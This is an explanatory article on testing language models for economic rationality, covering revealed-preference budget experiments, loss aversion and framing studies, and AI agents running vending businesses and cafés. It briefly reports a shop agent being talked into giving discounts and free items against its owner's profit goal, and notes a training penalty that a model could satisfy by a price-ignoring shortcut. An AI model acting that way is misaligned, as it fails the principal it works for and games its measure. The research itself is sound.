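# Economic rationality of language models in choice experiments and in running a business

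## What does economic rationality mean for a language model?

Economic rationality, in the textbook sense, means choosing as if trying to get as much as possible of something within a budget. Economists have tested people for it for decades, as well as monkeys, rats and pigeons. In 2023 they began testing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies have meanwhile started to let such programs run shops and cafés or manage a stock of goods, and the results are hard to reconcile with those of the experiments.

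*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT at the time, by having it divide 100 points between two goods 25 times at changing prices. Each set of 25 choices received a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the choices are consistent with pursuing a single goal. The model averaged at least 0.997 in each of four kinds of decision, and human subjects scored lower on the same tasks.

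Two years later, in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the newer model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the model replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

These results measure different things, so they can all be accurate. Most of the confusion on this subject comes from calling all of those things "rational".

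### Models, agents and prompts

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. Software passes the model's output to a tool such as an email program, a price list or an ordering system, returns the result as new text, and repeats. Developers steer both with a system prompt, the standing instructions that set the model's role and task. Under the shop's system prompt, the model was the owner of a vending machine, its task was to generate profits, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A month of running the shop produces more text than fits in that window, so Anthropic supplied a tool for keeping notes.

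The same model can play a cautious pensioner in one conversation and a stock trader in the next, and we wouldn't expect the two to invest alike. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) therefore proposes fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within that role. Strictly speaking, a rationality score describes a model together with its prompt. The test is whether the model's choices look like those of something with a goal, which doesn't require deciding whether the model wants anything.

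### Utility, expected value and risk aversion

Economists describe a goal with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Choosing well means getting the available outcome with the highest number. When outcomes are uncertain, economists start from the expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability.

In one of the practice questions that Chen and colleagues used, a chooser divides 100 points between two assets. Each point in asset A returns $0.80, each point in asset B returns $0.20, and a coin toss decides which asset pays out. Putting 90 points in A and 10 in B gives an even chance of $72 or $2, so the expected value is 0.5 × $72 + 0.5 × $2 = $37.

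Many people would take a sure $30 over that gamble. They are risk averse, meaning that they accept a sure amount below the expected value to avoid the risk. A utility function represents this by rising more slowly as the payoff grows. If the function is the square root, going from $0 to $4 adds 2 units of utility, while going from $64 to $68 adds only about a quarter of a unit. For the gamble on $72 or $2, the average of the two square roots is 4.95, which is also the square root of 24.50. A chooser with this utility function would therefore swap the gamble for any sure amount above $24.50.

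| Points in A / B | Payoff if A pays / if B pays | Expected value | Average square root | Equally good sure sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | $80 / $0 | $40 | 4.47 | $20.00 |
| 90 / 10 | $72 / $2 | $37 | 4.95 | $24.50 |
| 80 / 20 | $64 / $4 | $34 | 5.00 | $25.00 |
| 50 / 50 | $40 / $10 | $25 | 4.74 | $22.50 |
| 20 / 80 | $16 / $16 | $16 | 4.00 | $16.00 |

A chooser who cares only about expected value should put everything in A. One with the square-root function should put 80 points there, and one who cannot bear any risk should take the certain $16. None of the three is making a mistake. The square root is also a realistic curve here. When Chen and colleagues fitted a power function to the model's investment choices, they estimated an exponent of 0.488, close to the square root's 0.5. An exponent of 1 would mean indifference to risk. Their human subjects were more risk averse, with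 an exponent of 0.335.

### Consistency, optimality and profit

Different goals justify different rows of that table, so a researcher who has not fixed a goal cannot mark any single row wrong. The researcher can still test whether many choices fit together, a property called consistency. A utility function explains a set of choices if the chosen option always had at least as high a number as everything else the chooser could have afforded. The researcher does not supply this function and tests only whether one exists. For choices from budgets, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is a complete test, because the choices satisfy it exactly when some utility function explains them. Chen and colleagues measured this kind of consistency. In their system prompt they asked for "solutions that you like most" and named no goal, so they could hardly have measured anything else.

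Consistency is valuable because inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple will pay a cent for each swap and end up with the same fruit, three cents poorer. Economists call this a money pump. Passing the test is also a strong result. Andrews points out that no further test of the same choices could then show the model to be irrational in that sense. But he also writes that "coherence is not sufficient for good behavior," because many utility functions may fit the same choices and some of them are terrible.

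An agent can choose consistently and still fail to serve its owner's goal. Suppose a shop buys cans for $1 each and its owner wants to make as much profit as possible. The shop would sell 100 cans a week at $0.90, 60 at $1.50 or 40 at $2.00, for a weekly profit of −$10, $30 or $40. The agent running the shop picks $0.90 and, when the owner rules that price out, picks $1.50. These choices are consistent because both sell as many cans as the available prices allow. But $2.00 would have earned more both times, and the first choice loses money.

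Optimality means making the choice that best serves a given goal with the information at hand, so someone has to state the goal first. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) is a large test of optimality. It starts from the principle that a rational agent maximises its expected utility, breaks good decision-making into 64 elements, and uses multiple-choice questions with exactly one correct answer each. In a typical easy question, the model chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble with stated probabilities. Each answer can be marked wrong without comparing it to the model's other answers.

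A business agent's decisions should be judged against the goal of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. In *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up on the experiment, Anthropic suspects that many of the real shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the discounts might have been fairly consistent with a goal other than running a profitable shop. This explanation is a guess, and nobody tested the shop's decisions for consistency.

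Profit is a third, looser standard, because an agent can make a profit while deciding rather poorly. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) let five models each run a simulated network of vending machines three times. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital, yet four of the five models earned less on average than a fixed textbook policy for ordering and pricing that the researchers ran in the same environment. The shortfall can be much larger. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, the company that helped Anthropic set up its shop, the best model on the leaderboard in September 2026 turned $500 into about $15,500 over a simulated year. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

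(Shi and colleagues also use the word "consistency", for something else: how little a model's result varies from run to run. Three of their models had a similar relative spread, around 11%, although the best of them ended with about three times the assets of the worst. A model can be reliably mediocre.)

A good decision can also lose money. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) simulates an electronics importer that pays $15 to fly in a unit at short notice and $20 for every unit of demand it fails to meet. Ignoring storage and any later use of the unit, flying one in has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of needing it exceeds 75%. An agent that does so at 90% is right, even though one time in ten the unit won't be needed and the $15 will be wasted.

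Deb and Krishnan try to remove luck from the score. A random seed fixes every shock for all 26 weeks before the agent makes its first decision, so every policy they compare faces the same port delays and surges in demand. They then place each agent's costs on a scale where zero is the result of a simple restocking rule that ignores all warning signs, and one is the result of a policy that computes probabilities from the same weekly reports the agent reads. Because this reference policy doesn't use hindsight, the score mostly avoids penalizing the agent for not knowing the future. They disclose that the reference policy still has one advantage, because it knows the true probabilities that govern the simulated world and the agent gets only a description in words.

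No such correction exists for real businesses. In December 2026 Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported on 15 real online businesses, five for each of three current models, and all 15 lost money. Each business started with $1,000 and ran for 77 hours without human help, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, having calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. Although this strategy ranked best, whether it was a good decision depends on the model's reasons for it. According to *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, the model's conclusion rested more on pessimism than on data.

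Profit also depends on which costs are counted. The published losses of those 15 businesses leave out the cost of running the model. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days the fees for the model's computing match or exceed the café's takings.

### Three settings for the evidence

Researchers have collected evidence in three settings. In a choice experiment, a model picks from options whose payoffs, prices or probabilities are given in the prompt. In a simulated business, an agent runs a firm in a software environment for weeks or months of simulated time. In a field deployment, an agent manages real money, goods or customers.

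| | Choice experiment | Simulated business | Field deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who states the goal? | The researcher, or nobody | The designer, usually as one number to maximise | The owner, often loosely |
| Who lists the options? | The researcher, in full | The software limits the possible actions; the agent has to find the good ones | Nobody |
| How long does it run? | One question to a few dozen | Months to a year of simulated time | Days to months of real time |
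| Do errors carry over? | Usually not | Yes, through cash and stock | Yes, and through customers and suppliers too |
| Who controls luck? | The researcher | The designer, who can replay the same shocks | Nobody |

In a choice experiment, the researcher does most of a manager's work in advance by finding the two assets, working out their returns and assigning a probability to each. The model only has to compare the options, and it gets a new 100 points each round, however badly the last one went. This allows clean measurement but keeps the task narrow. Chen and colleagues list their two-good set-up among their study's limitations, along with a definition of rationality that leaves out the rules of thumb people use in practice.

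The simulated businesses also have a clear goal, but they lack most of the other simplifying conditions of choice experiments. According to its system prompt, the agent in Vending-Bench 2 will be "judged solely" on its bank balance after one year. In AutoVend, the goal is net assets after 180 days, meaning cash plus the cost price of all unexpired stock. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan, 20 empty machines and a catalogue of 1,372 products, but it does not know what customers want. An order takes about three days to arrive, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan.

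Mistakes in AutoVend have lasting effects. Money tied up in slow-moving snacks cannot buy better ones, the warehouse charges rent on them, and they expire after 30 or 90 days. Running out of a product can also distort the agent's information, because AutoVend shows sales but not unmet demand, and a product that was out of stock looks the same in the sales figures as one that nobody wanted. AutoVend's weakness is that it is partly invented. Shi and colleagues calibrated demand on the records of a real vending company, but they set the customers' response to prices themselves and did not check it against data, so the best price in AutoVend depends on their assumptions.

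Field deployments need no such assumptions, but they control almost nothing. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent running the Stockholm café was told to run it profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and figure out the operational details. The owner never said how much profit a friendly gesture was worth, so an observer cannot always tell a bad decision from a different reading of the job. Customers can also negotiate, whereas prices listed in a prompt are fixed. At Anthropic's shop, employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes and got some items free. And if the café loses money, there is no way to compare its results with those of a competent human running the same premises over the same months.

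In the two cases at the start, GPT-3.5-Turbo took the budget test and Claude Sonnet 3.7, a different company's model, ran the shop. Neither model did both, and the cases also differ on every row of the table. They therefore can't show that the same model reasons well about money when answering a prompt but badly when running a shop, or which of the differences would explain this.

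## How consistent are models when they divide a budget?

GPT-3.5-Turbo's average of at least 0.997 condenses 25 decisions into one number. The idea behind it only needs two.

### A contradiction in two purchases

A shop sells two goods. On Monday the first costs $1 and the second $2, and a customer with $100 buys 20 of the first and 40 of the second. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the customer, again with $100, buys 40 of the first and 20 of the second.

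| | Cost at Monday's prices ($1, $2) | Cost at Tuesday's prices ($2, $1) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's bundle (20, 40) | $100 (bought) | $80 |
| Tuesday's bundle (40, 20) | $80 | $100 (bought) |

On Monday, the customer could have bought Tuesday's bundle and had $20 left, so if the customer buys the best bundle the money allows, Monday's must be better. The same reasoning applied to Tuesday leads to the opposite conclusion. The customer bought more of whichever good was more expensive that day, and paid $200 for two bundles that would have cost $160 if bought on the opposite days.

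Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. A bundle is directly revealed preferred to another if the chooser took it when the other cost no more, and strictly so if the other cost less. If A is directly revealed preferred to B, and B to C, then A is revealed preferred to C through a chain, even if the chooser never faced A and C together. GARP requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, then B is not strictly directly revealed preferred to A.

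The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices obey this rule exactly when a utility function can explain them. The function must increase with the quantity of every good. Otherwise, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out, a function that gives every bundle the same utility would explain any data.

It is obvious that a contradiction rules out a utility function. The harder half of the theorem is that the absence of contradictions guarantees one. To find it, give each purchase t a utility u(t) and a positive number λ(t), roughly what an extra dollar was worth at the time. These numbers have to satisfy, for every pair of purchases s and t:

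u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − cost of bundle t at t's prices)

In words, bundle s can have a higher utility than bundle t only if s was too expensive when the chooser bought t, and then by at most the value of the extra money needed to buy it. For the customer above, the bracket is 80 − 100 = −20 on both days. Each bundle would therefore need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible. If the customer had bought the same bundles in the opposite order, the bracket would be +20 on both days, and equal utilities would satisfy both inequalities.

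### Measuring the size of a contradiction

GARP is pass or fail, and a single contradiction in 25 rounds is enough to fail. The CCEI measures how serious the failure is. It uses an efficiency level e between 0 and 1, and a bundle counts as affordable only if it cost no more than e times what the chooser spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which the choices pass GARP. At e = 0.90, the customer's budget counts as $90. The rejected bundle cost $80 on both days, which is still less than the budget, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.80, the rejected bundle costs exactly the reduced budget, so neither comparison is strict and the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.80, which loosely means that the customer wasted a fifth of the budget.

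Researchers have proposed several other measures, and the same two purchases give a different number on each.

| Measure | What it asks | Value for the two purchases |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | How far must the budgets shrink before the contradictions go away? | 0.80 |
| Money pump index | What share of the spending could a trader extract? | 0.20 |
| Houtman-Maks index | What share of the purchases fit together? | 0.50 |
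| Minimum cost index | How much money is at stake in the comparisons one has to ignore, as a share of all spending? | 0.10 |

The trader in the second row buys each bundle on the day it costs $80 and sells it on the day the customer pays $100. The trader earns $40 on sales of $200.

Andrews shows that the CCEI can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP. This can happen when a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one, because the slightest cut in the budget then removes the comparison. Money pump indices don't have this problem, but they can jump when a choice changes slightly. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range also avoids the problem, provided that the chooser spends the whole budget and bases each round's choice only on that round's prices and income, because exact ties then have probability zero.

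### GPT-3.5 against 347 people

Chen and colleagues tested the model in four domains. It divided its points between two risky assets, between money today and money in a month, between itself and a randomly matched stranger, and between meat and tomatoes. They ran the 25 rounds 100 times in each domain, for a total of 10,000 decisions. They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample and randomly assigned them to the original test or one of two altered versions.

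| Mean CCEI | People, original version | GPT-3.5, original version | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, 11 options listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original version, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each domain contained no GARP violations. To check whether random choices would do as well, Chen and colleagues simulated choosers who picked a random point on every budget line, and 99.9% of them violated GARP. The model also reacted to prices more reliably than people did. The correlation between the relative price of a good and the relative amount bought was between −0.95 and −0.99 for the model and between −0.67 and −0.83 for people, where −1 would mean that the amount always falls as the price rises. Raising the temperature,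 a setting that makes the model's output more random, left the scores about the same, although up to 9.8% of the answers became unusable.

The comparison with people makes the model look a little better than it should, because it compares 100 runs of one model with many different people, some of whom will have been tired or bored. Still, the model clearly did well on this version of the test.

The model did much worse on the altered prompts. In one alteration, Chen and colleagues changed the price format from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget unchanged. The mean score in the social domain fell to 0.698, and 88% of runs in that domain scored below 0.9. The model had largely stopped following prices. The correlation between price and quantity was close to zero for risk and time, and it was +0.27 in the social domain, where the model tended to buy more of whatever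 had become more expensive. In the other alteration, the model had to pick one of 11 listed divisions, and its food score fell to 0.780. People's scores also dropped in both versions, but by less.

Chen and colleagues had the model act as a man or a woman, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or a college education, and an Asian or an African American decision maker. Neither its scores nor its estimated preferences differed across these roles. The researchers take this as reassurance that the model is equally rational for everyone. But these characteristics did matter among their human subjects, so the lack of difference may mean that the model wasn't acting as the people described.

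### Newer models

Two years later, two of the same researchers and four new colleagues repeated the test in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025). They gave the risk and social tasks to two large models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two small ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Normally the model answered one round at a time, with the earlier rounds in its context. In one variation it received all 25 rounds in a single prompt, and in another it chose from 21 listed divisions of the budget.

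| Mean CCEI (risk / social) | Original version | All rounds in one prompt | 21 options listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

Listing the options had lowered GPT-3.5's scores in every domain. Wang and colleagues found that it still lowered the scores of small models, but not of large ones. They also tried 14 personas, this time including occupations, and none changed any model's score significantly. The variations they report do not include restated prices, which had produced the lowest score in 2023, so it is unknown whether newer models still have that weakness.

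Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports a conflicting result on roles. Wen had OpenAI's o1-mini make choices in two roles, and reports mean scores of 0.127 as a biotechnology expert and 0.298 as an economist. There is reason to doubt these extremely low scores, because Wen gives GPT-3.5's average in the 2023 experiment as 0.873, which matches none of the averages in the original paper.

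Low scores also appear in *PyGAAMAS*, an open test suite for agents that uses the same 25-round investment task. GPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 got a perfect 1.0, while Llama 3 ranged from 0.2 to 0.74 and another version of DeepSeek-R1 from 0.15 to 0.83. However, the project's documentation defines the budget as points multiplied by the return per point, which gives a portfolio's return rather than the amount spent on it. If two assets had returns of $0.80 and $0.20 that swapped between rounds, a model that put all its points in the higher-return asset each time would be perfectly consistent but would score 0.25 under that definition. If the project computed its scores as documented, the low ones may not indicate inconsistency.

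Models looked less consistent on a harder test. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) put five moral questions to 39 models, such as whether one may withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, the model had to pick one of 100 combinations of answers, constrained so that changing one answer forced a change in another, much as a budget does. Because a random menu may lack the combination a consistent chooser would want, Seror compared each model's score with those of random choices from the same menus. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than 95% of the random choosers. About two would do so by luck, so there is some evidence of consistency, but the test could not distinguish most of the models from random choosers.

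None of the budget tests that Andrews cited in August 2026 involved a model released that year, and no later test appears to have done so. The closest evidence on recent models comes from other kinds of test and is mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that several models behave like textbook rational agents in response to the economic content of portfolio choices, but not in response to economically irrelevant features. In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, which used 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the models frequently chose the safer of two gambles and then put a higher price on the riskier one. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a described person would pay for various items, and found that no single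 utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. However, their study tested the models' guesses about somebody else rather than the models' own choices.

The setup in *AllocBench* (2026) is the closest to an agent's work. Four frontier models had a limited budget to spend on types of event that might or might not recur. In an abstract game, they sensibly waited for signs of recurrence more than 70% of the time. When the same problem was framed as choosing which scripts to write for a stream of coding tasks, all four instead spent the budget on whatever came first.

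### What a high score leaves open

A chooser can score 1 without reading the prices. Suppose it puts 50 points on each good in every round. The product of two numbers that add up to 100 is largest when both are 50, and dividing by the prices to get quantities does not change which split is best. The chooser therefore behaves exactly like someone maximizing the product of the two quantities, which is a valid utility function. It would also pass the check on reactions to prices. Fifty points buy less of a good when its price goes up, so the correlation would be −1.

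GPT-3.5 followed a slightly more complex pattern than constant spending. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function in each of four domains, with a weight for the relative value of the two goods (in the risk domain, the better and worse payoffs) and an exponent for how readily the chooser switches to the cheaper one. An exponent of 0 means constant spending. Across the four domains, GPT-3.5's exponents were between 0.466 and 0.520, and its weights were within about 0.01 of one half. It seems odd to value a stranger's money, next month's money and tomatoes in nearly the same way. People did not, and gave their own payoff a weight of 0.735 relative to the stranger's.

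GPT-3.5 could have got these results by turning the two numbers in the prompt into a ratio and dividing its points in that ratio. With equal weights and an exponent of exactly 0.5, the best division gives each good points in proportion to how much one point buys. If a point returns $0.80 in asset A and $0.20 in asset B, 80 points go to A and 20 to B, the same division that the square-root investor preferred earlier. A model following this rule would produce almost the same estimates and score 1, whatever the goods were called. Nobody has checked whether GPT-3.5 did this, since the experiment did not look at how the model arrived at its answers. The rule would fit with the model's trouble with restated prices, where the numbers in the prompt no longer give the ratio directly. Chen and colleagues guess instead that the model fell back on a 50-50 split because such splits are common in writing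 about how to divide things. It can't have done so in every round, because then its score would have stayed at 1.

People use such shortcuts too. But because a model can score well by using one, a high score is weak evidence that the model weighed the alternatives, and it gives little reason to expect equally good choices in a task without a convenient ratio.

GARP also misses some obvious mistakes. In the risk domain, each asset has the same chance of paying out. Someone who always puts everything in asset A satisfies GARP, even though they give up money in rounds where A returns $0.20 a point and B returns $0.80. This is because GARP treats A and B as different goods, like meat and tomatoes, and allows a person to prefer one whatever the prices. Catching the error requires a stricter test that takes the probabilities into account. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) does this with human data by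 recomputing the CCEI under successively stricter theories, ending with expected utility. Each further drop in the score measures how far the choices depart from the added requirement.

The score also doesn't depend on the model's goals. In the social domain, a model that keeps every point scores 1, and so does a model that gives every point away.

Tests with two goods are also easier to pass, because purchases can be inconsistent only if some pair of them contradict each other. With three or more goods, a long chain of purchases can be inconsistent even when no two of them contradict each other. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026), for example, reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three assets 50 times. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the mean CCEI was 0.870, although the longer series of rounds must account for part of that.

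*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that with very many goods, even random choices almost always satisfy GARP. This is roughly because price changes tend to put earlier bundles out of reach. If someone spreads spending evenly over many goods, and half the prices then double while the other half fall by half, the old bundle costs 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 times as much. The chooser can no longer afford it on the same budget, so the new choice can't contradict the old one. A demanding test therefore depends on budgets that overlap, and the check against random choosers remains necessary however many goods there are.

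A chooser's consistency in an experiment may not predict the same chooser's consistency elsewhere. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, a study of people by an overlapping team, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) invited 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain to make 22 investment decisions of the kind described above. They compared the results with the chain's records of the same customers' spending on meat and vegetables over two years. The average scores were nearly identical, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the shop. But customers who were consistent in one were no more likely than others to be consistent in the other, on any of the four measures in the earlier table. Scores on different tasks within the experiment were correlated, at between 0.25 and 0.41.

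Shoppers' consistency in the experiment may not have correlated with their consistency in the supermarket because supermarket choices were noisier and depended on seasons and promotions, which an experiment leaves out. This result is not enough to conclude that the correlation would also be zero for language models. But the study undermines the assumption that the CCEI measures one general ability to decide well, and that assumption is the main reason to find a model's high score impressive.

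### Consistency as a training signal

Andrews is aware of most of these problems and still argues for using GARP, both to evaluate models and to train them. His main argument is that testing consistency doesn't require correct answers or human ratings, which most evaluations need and which are expensive. A computer can generate any number of budgets, give them to the model and check its replies for contradictions. Models don't tire after a few dozen rounds as people do, so the tests can be far more demanding than those economists run on human subjects. A second model could also search for the budgets most likely to make the first contradict itself.

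For training, he proposes a penalty of 1 − CCEI, which would be 0.20 for the customer in the shop and zero for a consistent chooser. The budgets would come from many contexts, such as groceries, a retirement portfolio or the hours of a working day. Developers would also describe the same budget in several ways and penalise the model if its choices differed between descriptions. This training would have targeted the weakness that GPT-3.5 showed when the prices were restated.

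GARP is the second of three such tests in Andrews's paper. The first concerns probabilities. A model that puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50% should be willing to pay $1.10 for two tickets, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if it doesn't, which guarantees a loss of 10 cents. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets guarantees a loss, and the size of the guaranteed loss can serve as a penalty. The third test asks whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function together explain a chooser's investments. A model could pass the first two tests and fail this one by stating coherent probabilities and then ignoring them when it invests. Andrews found no published use of the third test on a language model.

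He acknowledges several limits. Consistency doesn't make a goal good, so the penalties can only supplement other training. Choosing the axioms is also a matter of judgement. The third test would penalise a model for preferring known risks to unknown ones, though its users may want that caution. That test also covers only payoffs in money. He adds that the best-known evidence, the GPT-3.5 experiment, used two goods and rather few budgets.

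A model trained only on the GARP penalty could bring it to zero by ignoring prices and always spending half its budget on each good. Andrews says the penalty is not an objective in its own right, so he would presumably answer that nobody should train on it alone. But then the other training signals have to be strong enough to rule out such shortcuts, and his paper consists of definitions and proofs, with no training run to test whether they are.

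Aguiar and Kashaev also object that the penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways and that someone has to decide how heavily to weigh it. They cite 2022 research that found the CCEI highly sensitive to experimental design. Because they prefer to put the economics into the training data, they generated 50,000 artificial consumers whose choices satisfy GARP, used them to train Amazon's forecasting model Chronos-2, and tested it on the choices of the 154 real people. Its errors fell by 31% for the next round and by 17% to 18% over longer stretches, even though most of those people violate GARP. Chronos-2 only forecasts other people's choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether similar training would make a language model a more consistent buyer.

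## Do models weigh risks correctly, or share human biases?

Suppose a coin toss costs $5 on heads and pays $6 on tails. The expected value is 0.5 × $6 − 0.5 × $5 = +$0.50, so a business that took a thousand such bets could expect to make $500. Many people turn the bet down, and they could do so every time and still score 1 on a consistency test. Researchers test whether models weigh risks well by comparing the models' choices with expected values and with the biases that psychologists have documented in people.

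### Prospect theory and the coin toss

The best-known explanation for turning down the toss is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, such as what they have or expect. Someone who expected a refund of $100 and gets $80 feels a loss of $20. People give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. They also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

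In the formulas of prospect theory, a gain of x has the value x^α and a loss of x has the value −λx^β. A weight w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1 − p)^φ)^(1/φ) replaces each probability p. If φ is 0.6, which is roughly what experiments with people find, a 1% chance counts as about 6% and a 90% chance as about 70%. If α, β, λ and φ all equal 1, the formulas reduce to expected value.

For small sums and a fair coin, λ matters most. Kahneman and Tversky's estimate for people was 2.25, which makes a $5 loss weigh as much as a gain of $11.25. To measure λ, researchers can keep the gain fixed and raise the loss until the chooser refuses. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, used this series, in which tails always pays $6:

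| Loss on heads | Expected value | A chooser accepts if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | +$2.00 | 3.00 |
| $3 | +$1.50 | 2.00 |
| $4 | +$1.00 | 1.50 |
| $5 | +$0.50 | 1.20 |
| $6 | $0.00 | 1.00 |
| $7 | −$0.50 | 0.86 |

Someone who accepts the $4 toss and rejects the $5 one has a λ between 1.2 (6/5) and 1.5 (6/4). The researchers take the midpoint, 1.35.

This method is coarse. A chooser who cares only about expected value accepts the first four tosses, rejects the last and is indifferent to the $6 toss. The estimate is 1.10 if this chooser declines the $6 toss and 0.93 if they accept it, so any result in that range is compatible with no loss aversion.

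### Loss aversion

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) made an early attempt to fit these formulas to language models in *LLM economicus?* They asked nine models to compare gambles with lists of sure amounts. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo answered coherently enough to analyse. A model failed if, for example, it accepted a sure $50, rejected $60 and accepted $70. Both GPT-4 models were less loss averse than people. Neither distorted the probabilities of gains, but GPT-4 Turbo distorted the probabilities of losses more than people do. However, the prompt stated each gamble's expected value, which made the textbook answer easier to find.

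Newer models' choices come closer to maximizing expected value without this help. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine models choose between 50:50 gambles and sure amounts, with stakes of £0.20 to £12. They simulated 30 participants per model, each making 90 choices. The estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower one. When the two were equal, most models took the sure amount. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, took the gamble about half the time even when it had the lower expected value.

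Marks and Vollberg also had the same models rate how a single gain or loss would feel, from −50 to +50. Eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 or more at the top of the scale and equal losses only about halfway down. This asymmetry largely disappeared in the models' choices, so their reported feelings would have predicted their decisions poorly.

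*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found little loss aversion in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. The model used the stated probabilities almost exactly as given, but it strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one, even though nothing in the prompt suggested that the unknown chance was worse. This preference could matter in a business, where nobody supplies the probabilities.

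### Gain and loss wording

In a famous experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. People tend to choose the certain programme. When its outcome is described as 400 people dying, they tend to choose the gamble instead. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so neither choice is a mistake, but switching between them because of the wording is a framing effect.

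*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, November 2026) tested whether models choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. The scenarios were an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and each model saw every scenario in both wordings. In some runs, before choosing, the model could open a few of seven information cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case.

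| | Safe choices without cards (gain / loss wording) | Gap without cards | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 points | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

(Chandramouli and Gernand calculated the gaps before rounding.)

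Without cards, every model showed a large effect in the human direction, and the cards usually reduced it. Most of the cards gave reasons against gambling, and with loss wording the models had gambled more often than was consistent with their other answers. The cards could therefore have reduced the effect by pushing every answer towards the safe option, even if better-informed models still respond to wording.

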